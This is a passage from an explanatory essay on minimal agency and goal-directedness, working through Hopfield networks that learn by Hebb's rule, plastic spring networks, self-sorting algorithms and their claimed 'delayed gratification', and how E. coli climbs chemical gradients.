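Watson and his co-authors call such a network "self-modelling" because its weights become a model of its own behaviour. Weber and colleagues prefer "self-optimization", which avoids the dispute over whether internal models exist and what they represent. The same dispute arose over the thermostat, but the network can at least store a detailed record. The ball's momentum could record only one direction, whereas a network of 100 units has 4,950 links and can store about 14 separate patterns without errors.

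### States the network has never visited

In *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009) first tried the procedure on a ring of 100 units, with positive links that weakened with distance. Without learning, the network settled into many short blocks, whose units agreed with each other but not with those in the neighbouring blocks. With learning, the blocks grew over 5,000 rounds until the whole ring agreed. When they doubled the learning rate, the network locked into a state with two blocks instead.

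Another test used 20 groups of five units, with links of weight 1 inside groups and 0.01 between them. The units in each group quickly settle into the same state, either + or −, so there are 2²⁰ local minima, or more than a million. Only the two in which all the groups match have the lowest possible energy, −247.5. When half the groups are + and half are −, the energy is −197.5.

Watson, Mills and Buckley report in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* that this network reached one of the two best states from 0.08 per cent of random starts before learning and from 95.8 per cent after 150 rounds of learning. They also tested a network of 120 units with about eight links each, whose weights were +1 or −1 at random, so that no state could satisfy every link. Of the states this network settled in before learning, 99.56 per cent were worse than the one it most often settled in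 afterwards.

In the test with 20 groups, the learning network first reached a best state after 76 rounds on average. The same network without learning took 1,010 rounds on average, and had only about a 7 per cent chance of reaching a best state within 76. Learning must therefore usually enlarge the basin of the best state before the network first reaches it, rather than only helping the network remember a good state it found by chance.

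Counting agreements helps explain this. If the network settles with 14 groups on + and 6 on −, 106 of the 190 pairs of groups agree and 84 don't. Next time, other groups may be in the majority, but agreement will again be more common than disagreement if the majority is large enough. Over many rounds, nearly every link between groups gains more than it loses. The weights then favour a state in which all the groups agree, although none of the states the network learned from looked like that. Researchers who use these networks as memories call such unvisited minima spurious and treat them as errors, but here they are the source of the improvement.

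The method is useful only when the links between groups are neither extremely weak nor strong. If they are extremely weak, groups agree only slightly more than half the time, and the network needs so many examples that learning saves almost no time. If they are strong, the poor local minima disappear, leaving nothing to improve. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) shows how to turn any problem of logical constraints into weights, so the procedure applies to many practical tasks. But Weber and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the best solution and performs worse than programs made for such problems.

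### Frequent states and good states

Hebb's rule does not take a state's energy into account. *What can ecosystems learn?* (2015) stresses that the rule reinforces frequent combinations rather than those that are best by some measure. The procedure therefore depends on the network visiting better states more often. Watson and his co-authors expect this to hold in large systems of pairwise links, where deeper minima tend to have wider basins.

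The premise can fail in the four-unit network if we change only the order of the flips. Suppose the network picks units at random and flips each one if doing so lowers the energy at all. From +++−, flipping the fourth unit leads to −6 and flipping the third leads to −2. Both flips lower the energy, so each is equally likely to come first. The same is true of all 12 starting states in which at least one pair disagrees. On average, half of these lead to −6, and adding the two states that start there gives 8 out of 16.

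Units from different pairs now agree in half of the settled states and differ in the other half, so the cross links gain nothing on average. The pair links still gain L, which makes ++−− more stable with every round. However long the learning goes on, half of the starts still end at −2. The network succeeded earlier because, under that settling rule, it always made the best available flip. The better states had the same low energy under both rules, so a state's energy alone doesn't determine how often the network reaches it.

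Flips in random order do work in the network of 20 groups because the groups are larger than pairs. When the two units in a pair disagree, the strong link between them always outweighs the weak links to other units. But most random starts leave a group of five split three to two, and each unit on the larger side then has two neighbours that agree with it and two that disagree. Their effects cancel out, so the weak links to the other 95 units determine whether it flips. This makes the network more likely to settle into states with more agreement between groups. If all the local minima were equally likely, the two best would together attract about 0.0002 per cent of starts. Before learning, their actual share was about 400 times that.

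The premise therefore holds only for certain networks and ways of settling, so we have to check it in each case. When it fails, Hebb's rule keeps reinforcing mediocre states, because it includes no comparison that could reveal the failure.

The network has a similar weakness if the problem changes after learning. Suppose L has just passed 2 in the network that takes the steepest flip, and someone then reverses the original cross links to −0.5. The best states are now ++−− and −−++, but learning has added 1.5 to each cross link, leaving it at about 1. As a result, 14 of the 16 starts still lead to ++++ or −−−−, and further learning strengthens this tendency. Without learning, 14 starts would have led to the new best states. The network resembles the thermostat that keeps cooling a cold room after someone replaces its heater, except that the network could still have adapted if it had learned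 less before the change.

### A standard taken from the parts

Watson uses these networks to define scale-relative agency. A system is agential, in his sense, to the degree that its parts can form relationships that serve their own goals better than they could without those relationships. He measures this by comparing how well the same parts resolve the conflicts between them with and without this organisation. The measure doesn't require the whole to want anything, or even to benefit from surviving.

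We can apply this to the four units by adding up the weights of each unit's links, counting satisfied links as positive and unsatisfied ones as negative. In ++−−, every unit has a total of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 1. In ++++, every unit has 3. If unit 3 flips first in the move from ++−− to ++++, its total falls to −1 and unit 4's falls to −3, before both rise to 3. Only the second pair's totals fall temporarily, and all four units end with higher totals under their original links.

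This replaces a norm for the whole with norms for its parts, which Watson admits looks like robbing Peter to pay Paul. Nothing has shown that a unit ought to satisfy its links, the same doubt he raised earlier about the ball. He concedes of balls in hollows, "Maybe they are *supposed* to get stuck." The total doesn't supply a norm by itself, because it only describes what the links pull towards.

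He replies that the comparison is objective once we have settled on the goals of the parts, even if we chose those goals arbitrarily. He now asks how agency changes from one level of organisation to the next, rather than whether something is an agent in absolute terms. We could ask how agency changes between cells and the organism they form whether we thought both were agents or neither was.

The reply is only partly satisfying, since the mouse's score was also objective once someone had named the cheese as the goal. Still, Watson's standard makes it harder to pick a goal to suit the result, because we can observe what the parts tend to do before they become organised and judge their later behaviour by that tendency. Anyone who claimed that the four-unit network seeks disagreement would have to explain why its original links all favour agreement.

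Whether learning adds agency can also depend on how we divide the network into parts and what goals we give them. If we treat each pair as one part, whose two units always flip together, then moving from ++−− to ++++ is a single downhill step from −2 to −6. The pairs would reach the best state without any learning, so learning would add no agency. Or suppose that each pair's only goal is to agree internally. Both pairs already meet that goal in ++−−, so they gain nothing by moving to ++++.

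Watson accepts this consequence and says that an organism's agency may be different, or absent, if we define the agency of its parts differently. That makes his account relative to a frame, much as Abel and colleagues would expect, though here the frame is a list of parts and what each tends to do. Some ways of dividing a system into parts have better support than others. In the example, the pairs behave almost as single units after they have settled, but they don't start that way, and we need the individual units to explain what happens from a state like +−+−.

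Watson describes a model in which learning changes when units act, so that some groups of units come to move together. The system can then jump between good states without passing through the poor ones in between. It solves some problems much better than the networks described so far, but shows less delayed gratification. A temporary loss is therefore evidence that a system can get past a local minimum, but a more capable system might not need one.

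Oddly, Watson's measure also leaves no room for agency when the problem is easy. If the cross links in the four-unit network had a weight of 1.5 from the start, ++−− would not be stable, and every starting state would lead to a best state. Learning couldn't improve on this, so the network would get no credit for doing as well as possible. The measure captures how much the organisation improves on what the parts would achieve anyway, not how well the system performs.

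The total can also rise when some parts lose. All four units gained in the example, but in a network with mixed links, a change that helps one unit may hurt another. Watson applies his measure to bodies by supposing that each cell's goal is to survive and reproduce. Single cells don't normally form colonies of trillions that last for decades on dry land, so the cells of an animal do better together. But a body also controls which of its cells may reproduce, and the total doesn't show how evenly the cells share the benefit.

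### Learning without a designed rule

Someone programmed Hebb's rule into these networks. Watson asks whether a system is still an agent if a designer imposed its organisation, and suggests reserving the term for systems that can acquire their organisation themselves. He therefore needs examples in which nobody has supplied a learning rule for that purpose.

In the study of selfish components, each unit may adjust its own links to raise its own total. With the states fixed, it can do this only by strengthening satisfied links and weakening unsatisfied ones, which are the same changes Hebb's rule would make. A business does the same when it buys more from suppliers that suit its current plans. Watson and colleagues find that the whole network then improves as if someone had trained it, although every unit acts only for its immediate benefit. *What can ecosystems learn?* draws the same parallel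 for species, whose effects on one another change as natural selection acts on individuals. But these models still assume parts that maximise a payoff or evolve by selection.

Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, remove that assumption by using weights and springs. They simulate masses on a flat surface, joined by springs that are slightly plastic, as all real springs are. The energy stored in a spring is

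½k(r − l)²

where k is its stiffness, r its present length, and l its natural length, at which it exerts no force. The masses move quickly in the direction that reduces the total energy, which changes r. If a spring stays stretched or squashed for a long time, it also gives way a little, and its natural length creeps towards its present length:

rate of change of l = c(r − l)

The constant c is small, so the creep is slow. Both changes lower the same energy. The first corresponds to settling and the second to learning. No spring needs information about the rest of the network, and nobody added the creep to make the network learn.

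Each spring's natural length becomes an average of the lengths at which it has rested, with older lengths counting for less. Clay also keeps an imprint of what presses on it, but each new object overwrites the last. Springs record the distances between masses rather than the position of each mass, so a network of them can store relationships, as the links of a Hopfield network do.

Buckley and colleagues first let a network of 15 masses rest in one arrangement while the springs crept. They then released the masses from random positions, and more than 98 per cent of the trials ended in that arrangement. This shows memory but not improvement, because the arrangement was arbitrary.

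The improvement came from repeated scrambling. They joined half of all possible pairs among 300 masses with about 22,000 springs, and scrambled the positions each time the masses had settled and the springs had crept a little. To judge the results fairly, they put each final arrangement on a copy of the original springs, let it settle, and measured its energy. In 8 of 10 runs, the lowest energy was more than three standard deviations below the original network's average. The median across runs was 3.4 standard deviations below. If the logarithms of the energies follow a normal distribution, only about one random start in 3,000 would do that well.

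A second experiment separated the problem from the learning. One set of springs was perfectly elastic and never changed, while a weaker set could creep. After the shaking stopped, the weaker springs relaxed until they exerted no force, so the elastic springs alone held the masses in place. The arrangements were again exceptionally good, with 8 of 10 runs more than three standard deviations better than average. The network therefore does not succeed only by making its own problem easier. In a version with two-state units and a problem that is hard for computers in general, 8 of 10 runs were more than four standard deviations better than average.

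Buckley and colleagues call this process natural induction, where induction means drawing a general rule from particular cases. They define adaptation as getting better with experience at solving a problem, and reaching solutions better than the nearest local minimum. This excludes a ball rolling down a hill and a slowly cooling metal, which can escape poor arrangements through random motion but gets no better at doing so from one cooling to the next. By this definition, natural induction, like natural selection, can produce adaptation without a designer. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* has since used natural induction as a complement to natural selection in an account of cognition as a continuum.

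The simulations show that the effect needs neither selection nor a purpose-built learning rule, but they don't show how often it happens in nature. Buckley and colleagues don't claim that it is common. The masses have to settle well before the next shake, and many shakes have to arrive before the springs creep much. In the simulations, each shake scrambled the positions completely, and heavy damping kept the masses from bouncing for long. Gusts of wind disturb the springy parts of a bridge but seldom rearrange them completely. Buckley and colleagues expect a network to learn less from partial shakes, because the states it settles into would resemble one another.

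The network also has a limit that no timing can remove. Any set of examples fits many general rules. Seeing only white swans, for example, fits both the rule that all swans are white and the rule that all are white except the next one. A learning system must therefore favour some rules over others before it sees the examples, a preference called its inductive bias. The spring network favours rules about pairs, which suits the problems it solves because they consist of forces between pairs. Where good solutions depend on larger combinations that can't be detected from pairs, the same process could learn the wrong rules.

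### Physical networks with a teacher

Other researchers train physical networks to do set tasks. *The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2024) considers networks of springs, pipes or electrical resistors with inputs and outputs. For example, an experimenter might want a pull at one point of a spring network to move a distant point by a certain amount. The network first responds freely to the pull. The experimenter then nudges the distant point slightly towards the desired position, and each spring changes its stiffness according to the difference between its free and nudged states. Repeating this brings the free response closer to the desired one. Each spring uses only local information, and experimenters have built working versions from resistors and from springs.

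As in natural induction, the network moves downhill on two landscapes, quickly in physical energy and slowly in error at the task. The experimenter sets the second landscape by deciding what the right output is. So although these networks acquire their organisation through experience, their goal comes from outside, like the thermostat's.

Training also changes the material's physical properties. Stern and colleagues calculate that, for weak inputs, a trained network becomes softer, so it yields more to random forces, and its responses fall into fewer patterns, which align with the task. An observer could therefore learn something about whether a network was trained, and for what task, by pushing on it. In the case of the thermostat assembled by a storm, only history seemed to single out one effect as the goal. A trained network's present structure retains some of that history, though an accidental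 process that shaped a network in the same way would leave the same evidence.

Watson's definition counts the network of 20 groups as an agent relative to its units, because the relationships the units acquire satisfy their original links far better. It doesn't count the same network before learning, or four units that flip in random order, which learning doesn't help. Weber and colleagues also treat self-optimization as a model of minimal agency. The shaken spring networks meet Watson's definition too if we take the springs as parts that tend to relax, although Buckley and colleagues argue for adaptation rather than agency. Flint's definition counts all of these networks as optimizing systems, with or without learning, because they settle. Beni and Friston would exclude them all, because none represents what would happen if it acted differently. The final weights are enough to predict every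 flip, though Watson argues that they don't explain why the network has this organisation and not another. Calling the network an agent also compares it with what its units would have achieved under their original links, which we can't work out from the final weights alone.

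## Lists of numbers that sort themselves

A Hopfield network that learns can leave a poor state because its weights have changed, but a sorting procedure, a short program that puts a list of numbers in order, does not change as it runs. Even so, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, report that sorting procedures sometimes move away from their goal to get around an obstacle, and that numbers following the same rule cluster together although no rule specifies this.

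The model represents morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape. Each number stands for a cell that belongs at a certain place between head and tail. Zhang and colleagues chose sorting because its mechanism is fully known. If a living cell does something surprising, the cause may be a mechanism that biologists haven't found yet. A sorting procedure has only a few lines of code and involves no chance, so no hidden mechanism can be responsible for what it does. This simplicity also lets us check the findings by hand.

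### Three procedures

Normally, a single program reads the whole list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues wrote a second version of each sorting procedure, in which every number has its own rule and all the rules run at the same time.

- Bubble sort normally goes through the list from left to right, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until there is nothing left to swap. In the self-sorting version, each number swaps with its left neighbour if that one is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
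- Insertion sort builds up a sorted part on the left. It takes the next number and moves it left, one place at a time, until it fits. In the self-sorting version, each number waits until everything to its left is in order, then moves left for as long as its left neighbour is larger.
- Selection sort finds the smallest number it hasn't yet placed and swaps it into the next position. In the self-sorting version, every number first aims for the leftmost position. If the number there is larger, the two swap. If it is smaller, the number that wanted the position aims one place further right.

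Of the three algorithms, only bubble sort lets each number work with information about just its neighbours. In insertion sort, a number has access to all the values to its left, and in selection sort it can swap with a number at the far end of the list.

The lists held 100 numbers in random order. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues froze up to three of them to imitate damaged cells. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but other numbers can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is.

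To follow the progress of a list, they counted its errors, meaning numbers that are smaller than the number on their left. Sortedness is the percentage of numbers without such an error. Their score for delayed gratification, which Watson treats as the mark of goal-directed behaviour, compares a fall in sortedness with the rise that follows it:

delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

If sortedness drops from 60 to 58 per cent and then climbs to 63, the fall is 2 points, the rise is 5 and the score is 1.5. One figure caption in the paper leaves out the subtraction, which would raise every score by 1.

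### Steps backward

All the procedures took steps backward, including the conventional versions with a single controller. The self-sorting bubble sort scored 0.16 higher on average than the conventional one, and the two insertion sorts hardly differed. Selection sort had the highest scores, and its conventional version scored 2.77 higher than the self-sorting one. So whatever the score measures doesn't require the numbers to sort themselves.

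A random walker also moves away from its goal now and then, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether obstacles made a difference. The self-sorting bubble sort scored 0.24 with no frozen numbers, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Insertion sort's score rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and selection sort's showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to their circumstances. They contrast this with William James's example of two magnets that never go around the piece of wood separating them.

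A list of four numbers is enough to test this interpretation. In 2 4 1 3, the only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1, so bubble sort has to swap them first. The table shows the list at each step until it is sorted. Its last column counts all pairs in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours, a measure that Zhang and colleagues did not use.

| List | Neighbours in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
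|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 1 3 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

By the first count, the list's sortedness falls from 75 per cent to 50 and then rises to 100. This gives a delayed gratification score of 1, although nothing is frozen and there is no obstacle to get round. By the second count, the list becomes steadily more sorted.

This is true of every list. When two neighbours swap, each stays on the same side of all the other numbers, so only their own order changes. If they were in the wrong order before, the second count falls by one. Bubble and insertion sort only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, with or without a controller. Frozen numbers prevent some swaps but don't add any that would raise the count.

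Selection sort can swap numbers that are far apart, so it needs a separate check. As Zhang and colleagues describe the rule, a number swaps only with a larger number at a target position to its left, so the swap puts that pair in order. If a number positioned between the two is larger than both or smaller than both, it doesn't affect the change in the count of out-of-order pairs. If its value is also between theirs, it was out of order with both before the swap and is in order with both afterward. The count therefore falls by one, plus two for every such number. Swapping 3 and 1 in the list 3 2 1 lowers it from 3 to 0.

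So whether any of these procedures ever moves away from the goal depends on the measure. Both counts reach zero only when the list is sorted, and neither is obviously the true distance to the goal. If the measure is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, every swap lowers the count. Without frozen numbers, the sorted list is then the only local minimum, because any other list contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them would lower the count.

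Someone could defend the original interpretation by arguing that whether a path is a detour always depends on the measure. The Hopfield network also moved steadily downhill when measured by its current weights, and climbed only when measured by its original ones. And the list 2 4 1 3 is a local minimum if height is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Swapping any two neighbours raises that number from 1 to 2, so a procedure that tried to reduce it at every step would get stuck.

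The reply is correct about the landscape, but the sorting procedure escapes only because it never follows that landscape. It doesn't count the errors in the list, and it doesn't accept a loss now for a gain later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lack of monitoring may help, since a procedure that checked how sorted the list was might not go backward. The Hopfield network's detour, by contrast, depended on what it had learned.

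The rise in the scores with more frozen numbers is real, since frozen numbers change which swaps are possible and therefore the path the list takes. But most of each score was present with no frozen numbers, 0.24 out of 0.37 for bubble sort and 1.1 out of 1.19 for insertion sort, and the rule behind each swap is the same with or without them.

### Getting round a frozen number

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the detour with a 3 that can't move into the third position because the number there is frozen. It moves into the fourth position instead, which lowers the sortedness until a 5 and a 6 have swapped. The list 1 2 4 5 6 3, with a frozen 4, is an example. The 3 swaps with the 5, giving 1 2 4 3 6 5, and then the 5 and the 6 swap, giving 1 2 4 3 5 6. The number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, while the number among all pairs falls from 3 to 2 to 1.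 The detour in this list would score zero by the formula, because the sortedness rises only as much as it fell. The 3 can take the fourth position only if its rule treats a frozen number like a smaller one and moves its target one place to the right.

The self-sorting versions left fewer errors than the conventional ones when some numbers were frozen. Their error count depended on the sorting procedure and on whether other numbers could move the frozen ones.

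| Self-sorting procedure | Errors with 1 frozen | With 2 frozen | With 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The rules explain the results for immovable numbers almost exactly. In bubble sort, nothing can pass an immovable number, so the parts of the list on either side of it sort themselves separately. The largest number on the left ends up next to the immovable number and is usually larger than it, while the smallest number on the right ends up on its other side and is usually smaller. That makes two errors, unless the immovable number is larger than everything on its left or smaller than everything on its right. If its position and value are random, the average is 1.90 errors, and the experiment gave 1.91.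 In selection sort, numbers can jump over the immovable number, so the other 99 get into order around it and it causes only one error, as the experiment found.

Zhang and colleagues describe their rules as having no feedback, because the rules don't check whether a number's last move worked. But after a failed swap, the number still has the wrong neighbour beside it at the next comparison, so the rules trigger another attempt. This is feedback in much the same sense as a thermostat's, because the rules respond to the order of the list as a thermostat responds to the temperature of the room.

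The second count also explains why Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in swaps between the self-sorting and conventional versions of bubble and insertion sort. Each swap of neighbours corrects exactly one pair, so for the same starting list, both versions must make the same number of swaps, one for each wrongly ordered pair. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half the pairs in a random list are in the wrong order, which makes 2,475 swaps. The self-sorting bubble sort took 2,448.8 swaps on average, and the self-sorting insertion sort took 2,482.8.

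Differences appeared once Zhang and colleagues counted comparisons as well as swaps. Conventional bubble sort took 1.5 times as many steps as its self-sorting version, and conventional insertion sort took about twice as many as its self-sorting version. They think this is because a number that sorts itself stops comparing once it is in place. Self-sorting selection sort made 11 times as many swaps as the conventional version and took 1.17 times as many steps in total.

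### Numbers that gather by type

Because each number followed its own rule, numbers in the same list could follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and every mixture still sorted the list completely. They then measured how often a number's neighbour followed the same rule. In mixtures of two rules, this was 50 per cent at the start, and it had to return to about 50 per cent at the end because the final order depends only on the numbers' values.

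In between, clustering peaked at 72 per cent for bubble and selection sort, 69 per cent for selection and insertion sort, and 65 per cent for bubble and insertion sort. No number has access to information about which procedure another follows. However, clustering also rose above 50 per cent in control runs, where the two types had different labels but followed the same procedure, with peaks of 65, 57 and 61 per cent respectively. The mixed pairs therefore exceeded their controls by 7, 12 and 4 percentage points.

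Zhang and colleagues propose that clusters form because numbers with a faster procedure reach their part of the list first and stay together there until the slower ones arrive and separate them. To test this, they used lists with ten copies of each value from 1 to 10, in which numbers using the same procedure could stay together even in the finished list. The two mixtures that included selection sort, which needs the fewest swaps, were still clustered at the end, at 65 and 70 per cent. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which need about equally many swaps, clustering peaked early and did not last. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in efficiency can explain this pattern.

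They nevertheless write that the numbers act as though they had a strong affinity for their own kind. In *Conversation 1 between Gunnar Babcock, Daniel McShea, Mark Solms, and Michael Levin*, Levin goes further and calls the clustering a side quest that is "neither explained nor forbidden by the physics." The explanation by speed makes this view hard to defend. Fast runners in a road race also end up near each other, whether or not they want to. The numbers would show an affinity only if they stayed together when speed could not account for it.

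In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* (2026), the forum user vladiim draws on a podcast by Brett Hall to raise a different objection. Once every number acts for itself, Zhang and colleagues are studying a group of interacting parts rather than the original procedure, and John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection is fair for the clustering, which can't occur when one program controls the whole list, but it doesn't affect the steps backward, which the conventional versions also take.

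The same group has since mostly studied other simple systems. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* lists 2026 papers on learning in simulated ecosystems and on problem solving in a model of metabolism, but no title indicates a further study of sorting.

One experiment goes beyond the argument about pairs. Zhang and colleagues put numbers that sorted upward in the same list as numbers that sorted downward. Each type could undo the other's sorting, so the count of wrongly ordered pairs no longer had to fall. The lists settled at between 38 and 74 per cent sortedness, depending on the mixture, and neither type reached an overall goal.

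Zhang and colleagues ascribe minimal agency to the numbers, and goals in roughly Nagel's sense to the list. Under Flint's definition, the list is also an optimizing system, because it ends up sorted from any starting order. Levin sets the threshold even lower, and in the discussion with Babcock and colleagues he places even a roller coaster car running downhill slightly above zero. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the list unless its programmers are part of the system, because the rules would stay the same if swaps had different effects. Watson's definition seems to exclude it too, since the numbers form no relationships that help them sort better the next time.

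Solms, a neuroscientist, hesitates to call anything an agent if its behaviour is entirely predictable. Babcock replies that predictability depends on what an observer knows and is irrelevant to agency. Solms accepts from Levin's account that the list finds a new solution to its problem, but he still sees no sign that the problem matters to the list, in the sense of having consequences for its existence.

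## A bacterium swimming towards food

A bacterium that stays away from food eventually starves, so it has something to lose, unlike a list of numbers that stays out of order. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, also makes and replaces its own parts, which none of the systems discussed so far can do. Many writers on agency therefore place the first agents among bacteria. Biologists have a nearly complete mechanistic explanation of how *E. coli* finds food, so we can ask what calling it an agent adds.

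### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by turning several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a teaching text, describes two kinds of movement. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the cell swims forward for about a second, which biologists call a run. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the flagella fly apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, random direction.

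The cell finds its way to food by comparing concentrations of an attractant, usually a food, over time as it swims. When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. This way of climbing a chemical gradient is a form of chemotaxis. The cell is too small to navigate by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that random knocks from the surrounding water would turn it round before it could measure the difference reliably.

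Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second and starts equally many runs in each direction. Its upward runs last 1.3 seconds on average and its downward runs 1.0. An average pair of runs takes it 26 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 6 micrometres in 2.3 seconds, or about 2.6 micrometres a second. At that speed, the cell needs a little over an hour to climb one centimetre, which it could swim straight in about eight minutes. Counting the time it spends tumbling lowers its climbing speed to 2.4 micrometres a second. Real runs point in every direction, so the same difference in run times would produce an even slower climb.

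Over short periods, random motion hides this drift. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) puts the random spread of cells after a time t at roughly √(2Dt), where D is about the square of the speed times the duration of a run. For our cell, the spread is about 96 micrometres after 10 seconds, while the drift is only 26. After 1,000 seconds, the spread is about 960 micrometres and the drift 2,600. We would have to watch for a couple of minutes before we could expect to see which way the cell was heading.

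### A chemical memory

To lengthen the runs that take it towards food, the cell has to compare the present concentration of attractant with a recent one. Receptors on its surface bind the attractant and control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the motors switch to clockwise rotation, and the cell tumbles. Attractant makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less.

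A slower process restores CheA's activity after a rise in attractant. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly tumble at all, and a further rise in concentration would make no difference. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, and does so faster when CheA is active. When attractant rises, CheA activity drops, CheB removes fewer methyl groups, and they build up until activity has recovered.

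A simplified version of this loop needs only two equations:

activity = m − s

rate of change of m = k × (baseline − activity)

Here s is the effect of the attractant, m is the effect of the methyl groups, and k sets how fast they change. Suppose the baseline is 1, s is 2 and m is 3, so activity starts at its baseline. If s jumps to 2.5, activity drops to 0.5. Because activity is now below 1, methyl groups build up until m reaches 3.5, which brings activity back to 1. Engineers call this integral feedback because m adds up the error over time, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't do. As *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains, the sum keeps growing until the output is back at its baseline.

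The methyl groups also serve as the cell's memory. In these equations, m minus the baseline is an average of past values of s, weighted towards recent ones. Activity therefore falls below its baseline whenever current conditions are better than the recent average, and the cell keeps swimming. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this mechanism as a device that measures a rate of change and smooths out fast noise.

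Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured how long this memory lasts. They gave single cells small steps in the concentration of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*, and found a typical adaptation time of 7.4 seconds. This means a concentration from 7.4 seconds ago counts for a little over a third as much as the current one. The influence of past slopes on the heavy ball's velocity fades in the same way, but the methyl groups summarise concentrations instead of slopes.

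This loop holds CheA activity steady, but steady activity does not in itself help a hungry cell. A well-fed cell and a starving one can both have baseline activity if their surroundings don't change. We therefore can't identify the cell's goal with the set point of its feedback loop, the way we can with a thermostat.

### Why the return is exact

*E. coli* can follow gradients at background concentrations that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. It can do this only if activity returns to the same baseline each time, and it isn't obvious why the methyl groups should build up by exactly the right amount. In one of the two models Biocircuits compares, CheB removes methyl groups from active and inactive receptors alike. Activity then returns exactly to baseline only if the amounts of the enzymes are finely adjusted, and the adjustment that works for one pair of concentrations fails for another.

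The second model assumes that CheB works only on active receptors, and that CheR has so many receptors to work on that it always runs at full speed. The number of active receptors then settles where removal balances addition:

active receptors = K × R / (B − R)

R and B are the maximum speeds at which CheR and CheB can work, and K is a constant that describes how readily CheB acts on receptors. The attractant doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the level at which activity settles, but the enzymes can. If B is 3 and R is 1, activity settles at K/2. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, R becomes 2 and activity settles at 2K, four times as high. Activity still returns to this new baseline after every change in attractant.

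Barkai and Leibler studied a fuller model with several methyl groups per receptor. They changed all its chemical constants at random, thousands of times, and simulated how the cell would respond to a sudden rise in attractant. Adaptation often stayed nearly exact even when the changes to the constants, multiplied together, came to a factor of 10,000 or more, though the time it took varied widely.

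Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living bacteria, engineered so that they could set the amount of CheR. They added a large dose of attractant and filmed the tumbling. The baseline tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed strongly with the amount of CheR, but the precision with which the cells returned to their baseline did not. This precision therefore comes from how the reactions are connected, and no part of the cell has to monitor it.

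### How much the cell can sense

Attractant molecules reach the cell at random moments, so even a perfect count of them would give only an estimate of the concentration. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out this physical limit in 1977 and argued that bacteria come close to it. With the values that Mattingly and colleagues use, about 120,000 molecules of aspartate reach the cell's sensor each second at a concentration of one micromole per litre. A random count of that size typically varies by its square root, about 350, or 0.3 per cent. If the concentration rises by 10 per cent per millimetre, a one-second run straight up the gradient raises it by only 0.2 per cent, which is less than the random variation, so even a perfect count would often indicate the wrong direction after one run.

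*E. coli* performs far worse than a perfect counter of molecules would. Mattingly and colleagues compared the information that arriving molecules carry about how fast the concentration is changing with the information that reaches CheA. In very shallow gradients, at most 1.4 per cent of the information reached CheA. In the steepest gradient they considered, where the concentration rises by about 40 per cent per millimetre, the share was about 10 per cent. A typical cell gets about 0.01 bits a second in a gradient a centimetre long. At that rate it needs 100 seconds, and nearly as many runs, to gain one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Most of the loss comes from random fluctuations in the cell's own signalling.

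In simulations that Endres reviews, a cell that used all the available information would still climb the gradient only a few times faster. The gain is small partly because the maximum drift speed grows with the square root of the information, so a hundred times as much information raises that maximum only tenfold.

Endres argues that the way the cell moves also protects it from noise. Suppose that noise lengthens half of our cell's runs in each direction by 0.2 seconds and shortens the other half by the same amount. Upward runs still last 1.3 seconds on average and downward runs 1.0, so the drift is still 2.6 micrometres a second. Noise would slow the cell more if it estimated the direction of the food and swam that way. It would climb at 20 micrometres a second if it always chose correctly, at 10 if it chose correctly three times in four, and not at all if it guessed. Amoebae of the slime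 mould *Dictyostelium*, which compare concentrations across their bodies, become less accurate as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

The cancellation holds only in shallow gradients and when the noise affects upward and downward runs equally. Mattingly and colleagues argue that a lack of information limits how fast *E. coli* climbs, so the two sides disagree about how much the noise slows the cell. Endres proposes to settle this by varying the noise and measuring the drift.

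The cell's average movement resembles gradient ascent, which is gradient descent turned uphill, with noise added at each step:

new x = x + η f′(x) + noise

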